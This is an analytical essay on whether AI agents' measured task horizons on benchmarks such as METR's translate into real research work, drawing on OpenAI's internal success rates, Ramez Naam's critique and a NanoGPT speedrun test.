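Kwa and colleagues, who introduced the time horizon, also rated their longer tasks for "messiness", meaning how much they shared such features of real work. Models did worse on messier tasks, and none succeeded on more than 30 percent of the messier half. Witkin thinks there is a strong case for treating that 30 percent ceiling as METR's main result. But Kwa and colleagues also found that, for models up to early 2025, success rose about as fast on the messier half as on the tidier half.

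Even among checkable tasks, horizons vary a lot. When METR later applied its method to other fields, it found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models processed images poorly.

### Tasks that need judgment

In METR's update of 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues tested public models on abilities that matter for automating AI research. They used longer coding tasks and tasks that depend on judgment. In one judgment task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

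The evaluation-design result is hard to interpret. According to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review, METR's employees found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The same summary describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both could be true if a proposal can clear the bar by being competent, even if METR wouldn't use it. In that case, models have improved at designing evaluations, but not enough to save METR's researchers any work.

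METR's staff are well placed to judge the designs because they design evaluations professionally. But they are a small group with particular needs, and another organisation might have found some of the designs useful. Two verbal ratings a year apart are also not enough to calculate a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish.

The philosophy task may resemble one that METR (2026) used in September to test Opus 5.5 before its release. That task was based on a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. Ratings let researchers score a model even when no program can determine which argument is best. But if the ratings come from people, a model with better judgment than those people would lose marks for disagreeing with them. This isn't a problem yet if models are still below human level, but it would become one as they improved.

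METR's results therefore support a gap between coding and judgment, but they don't show whether it is growing. METR's study of Anthropic doesn't show this either. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the index the study is based on measures easily verified tasks and may overstate the real improvement.

### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how AI agents do at real assignments. In September, it described using an AI classifier to judge whether tasks in its researchers' sessions with coding agents succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need and left out those with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but in the last six months, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

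OpenAI updated its method and extended the series in November. Between March and October, the agents' success rate doubled to 46 percent on two-to-four-hour tasks and rose from 13 to 35 percent on four-to-eight-hour tasks. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the agents completed these tasks without human intervention. OpenAI and the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* show that results varied widely by type of work.

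| Type of task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code to run finished models for users | 25% |

The coding tasks rank at the bottom, although they would be near the top if checkable work were always the easiest for AI. TechRadar gives higher rates for communication (69 percent) and analysis (58 percent) than for research infrastructure (43 percent). The coding tasks may simply be longer. It is also easier to tell that a program has crashed than that a summary has missed the point, so the classifier may miss more failures in written work.

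In September, OpenAI also said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It may not do so reliably. If METR's formula fits the October success rates and still holds for longer tasks, an agent would complete a three-day task on its own about 17 percent of the time.

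An agent that fails more than half the time can still be useful if people can spot its failures quickly. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task with a 46 percent chance of success and does the work by hand if it fails. On average the agent saves 83 minutes, before counting the time spent writing the request and checking the result. If those steps take 30 minutes, the researcher still saves 53 minutes on average, but if they take 90 minutes, the researcher loses 7.

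In a survey of 101 people in OpenAI's research organisation, the median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months to keep the best coding agents, though the trade was hypothetical. The staff also said that agents were still worse than people at choosing promising ideas and judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing, which fits METR's results.

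### Sixteen minutes or nine hours?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses such data to argue that charts like METR's badly mislead people about AI's abilities. He calculates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, after raising the figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. In a similar chart for a single period, which Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model, he finds an 80 percent success rate on tasks of about nine minutes.

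He compares these with the horizons one would predict from the Epoch Capabilities Index. The predictions are about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times longer than its figure, and about six hours for Google, 41 times longer.

Some of that gap may come from the predictions, because nine hours is an extrapolation. The longest 80 percent horizon on METR's old chart was about four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is only 15 times as long as 16 minutes. OpenAI's October agents were probably better than Mythos Preview, though, so a fair comparison would give a gap of more than 15 times.

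The two measures may also count human time differently. METR's horizons are based on how long tasks take skilled newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times longer than maintainers on METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who already knows the code, its 16 minutes would be between 80 minutes and nearly five hours on METR's scale, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to between twofold and sevenfold. OpenAI describes its times only as estimates of how long a human would take, so familiarity with the code could explain most of the gap or very little of it. Naam acknowledges this difference but puts it at no more than about tenfold, which he thinks is too small to explain a 33-fold gap.

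Even a small share of impossible requests can also shorten an 80 percent horizon considerably. The hypothetical model used earlier to explain METR's formula had an 80 percent horizon of 48 minutes. If one request in ten is impossible, whatever its length, the model has to complete 89 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall, which it can do only for tasks of up to about 22 minutes. If one request in five is impossible, even a perfect model only just reaches 80 percent. Naam's adjustment is meant to deal with this, and he says the remaining uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

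METR's models work alone, but in September OpenAI counted real-work successes that needed human help. Counting those successes raises the real-world figures, so human help can't explain why the agents look worse at real work.

### Is the gap widening?

A constant difference in how people measure time changes the horizon's length but not how fast it grows. If experts are always ten times faster than newcomers, the real-world horizon is ten times shorter but doubles just as often. If one request in ten is always impossible, the horizon is also shorter but grows at the same rate. So these explanations don't answer Naam's more important claim, that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

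OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check over a slightly longer period. The table shows METR's formula fitted to the March and October results, assuming that tasks in the two groups take about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their time ranges.

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6-fold | 5 months |
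| 80 percent | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold | 19 months |

With a doubling time of four months, horizons would have grown 3.4-fold in those seven months. On real tasks, the horizon at a 50 percent success rate grew not much slower than that, while the horizon at 80 percent barely grew. Agents could complete much longer tasks about half the time, but their reliability on short tasks improved little.

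The 80 percent figures are fragile because they use success rates on tasks of several hours to estimate performance on tasks of a few minutes. If the October rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 32 percent instead of 35, the 80 percent horizon would have been 28 minutes and its doubling time about six months. A worse result on long tasks lengthens the 80 percent horizon here because it makes the fitted curve steeper. Naam's estimate should be better than this one because he had OpenAI's monthly charts, but four months is still a very short time to measure a trend.

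Changes in what people delegate could also distort the growth rate. Suppose an agent succeeds at 79 percent of tasks that involve monitoring training runs and 25 percent of tasks that involve writing the code that runs finished models. If its tasks are split evenly between the two, its overall success rate is 52 percent. If researchers come to trust it with more of the hard work, and coding rises to 70 percent of its tasks, the overall rate falls to 41 percent even though the agent is just as good as before. Defenders of the benchmark trend usually make this argument, and OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate.

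But the mix of tasks could have changed in the opposite direction. OpenAI's September figures show especially notable increases in the use of agents for technical help and monitoring, the two types of task with the highest success rates in November. If that also happened within each length group, the rise from 23 to 46 percent would overstate how much the agents improved. Researchers also report giving agents longer and higher-level tasks, which would make the rise understate the improvement, and the published figures don't show which effect was larger.

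### Evidence from outside the companies

Independent tests avoid the problem of staff choosing the tasks, though they cover far fewer tasks. METR ran one on a task that a program can score. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how six models worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated from an AI model's estimates and interviews with two contributors that people need about 16 hours of work for each further 1 percent cut. At $150 an hour that costs about $2,500, though METR stresses that the estimate is very uncertain.

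The models started from the record of March 2026 and could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. METR calculated an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The highest was $3,300, with which people would achieve about 1.3 percent. If that was Opus 4.8's horizon, the model made nearly all its gains with the first $3,300 of its $10,000 budget.

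This suggests that agents can run out of good ideas even when feedback is fast and exact. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70 percent of the agents' ideas could go into the project but found many of them unoriginal. The newer models still did better than the older ones, and the tested models now have successors.

### A fixed delay or a slower trend

If real work lags behind benchmarks by a fixed factor, continued doubling of task lengths will make up for it fairly soon. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. At one doubling every four months, OpenAI's agents would do real nine-hour tasks with 80 percent success by about the middle of 2028. Naam finds that the original AI 2027 scenario overstates real task lengths more than 100-fold, but he acknowledges that even a 100-fold gap is only seven doublings, or a little over two years. On this view, benchmark gains predict later gains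 in real work, and the failures of today's agents at office work are not a good reason to dismiss them.

If the real-world horizon doubles every 19 months instead, it will reach nine hours around 2034. Agents could then score extremely well on well-specified tasks while companies still had to supervise them closely on everything else.

For work that people can check easily, the evidence favours a fixed delay between benchmark gains and gains on real work. At a 50 percent success rate, OpenAI's agents have improved on real tasks nearly as fast as models improve on benchmarks, and a researcher who can throw away bad results doesn't need a much higher success rate. By mid-October, over two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, which makes sense only if they can deal with the failures quickly.

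The case for a slower trend is stronger for work that nobody can check quickly. The rough estimate of the 80 percent horizon hardly moved, and METR's staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful. But these findings come from a few months of data and one organisation's opinions. They are much stronger evidence that agents are currently unreliable at such work than that progress is slow.

OpenAI could test the two views fairly directly by keeping a fixed sample of its researchers' old requests and running each new model on the whole sample. It could also time people who know the code and people who don't on the same tasks. Changes in what researchers delegate would then not affect the results, and the two sets of human times would show how much of the 33-fold gap depends on whose times are used. OpenAI would also have to keep the sample out of its training data, which is difficult because it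 trains models to do the same kind of work.
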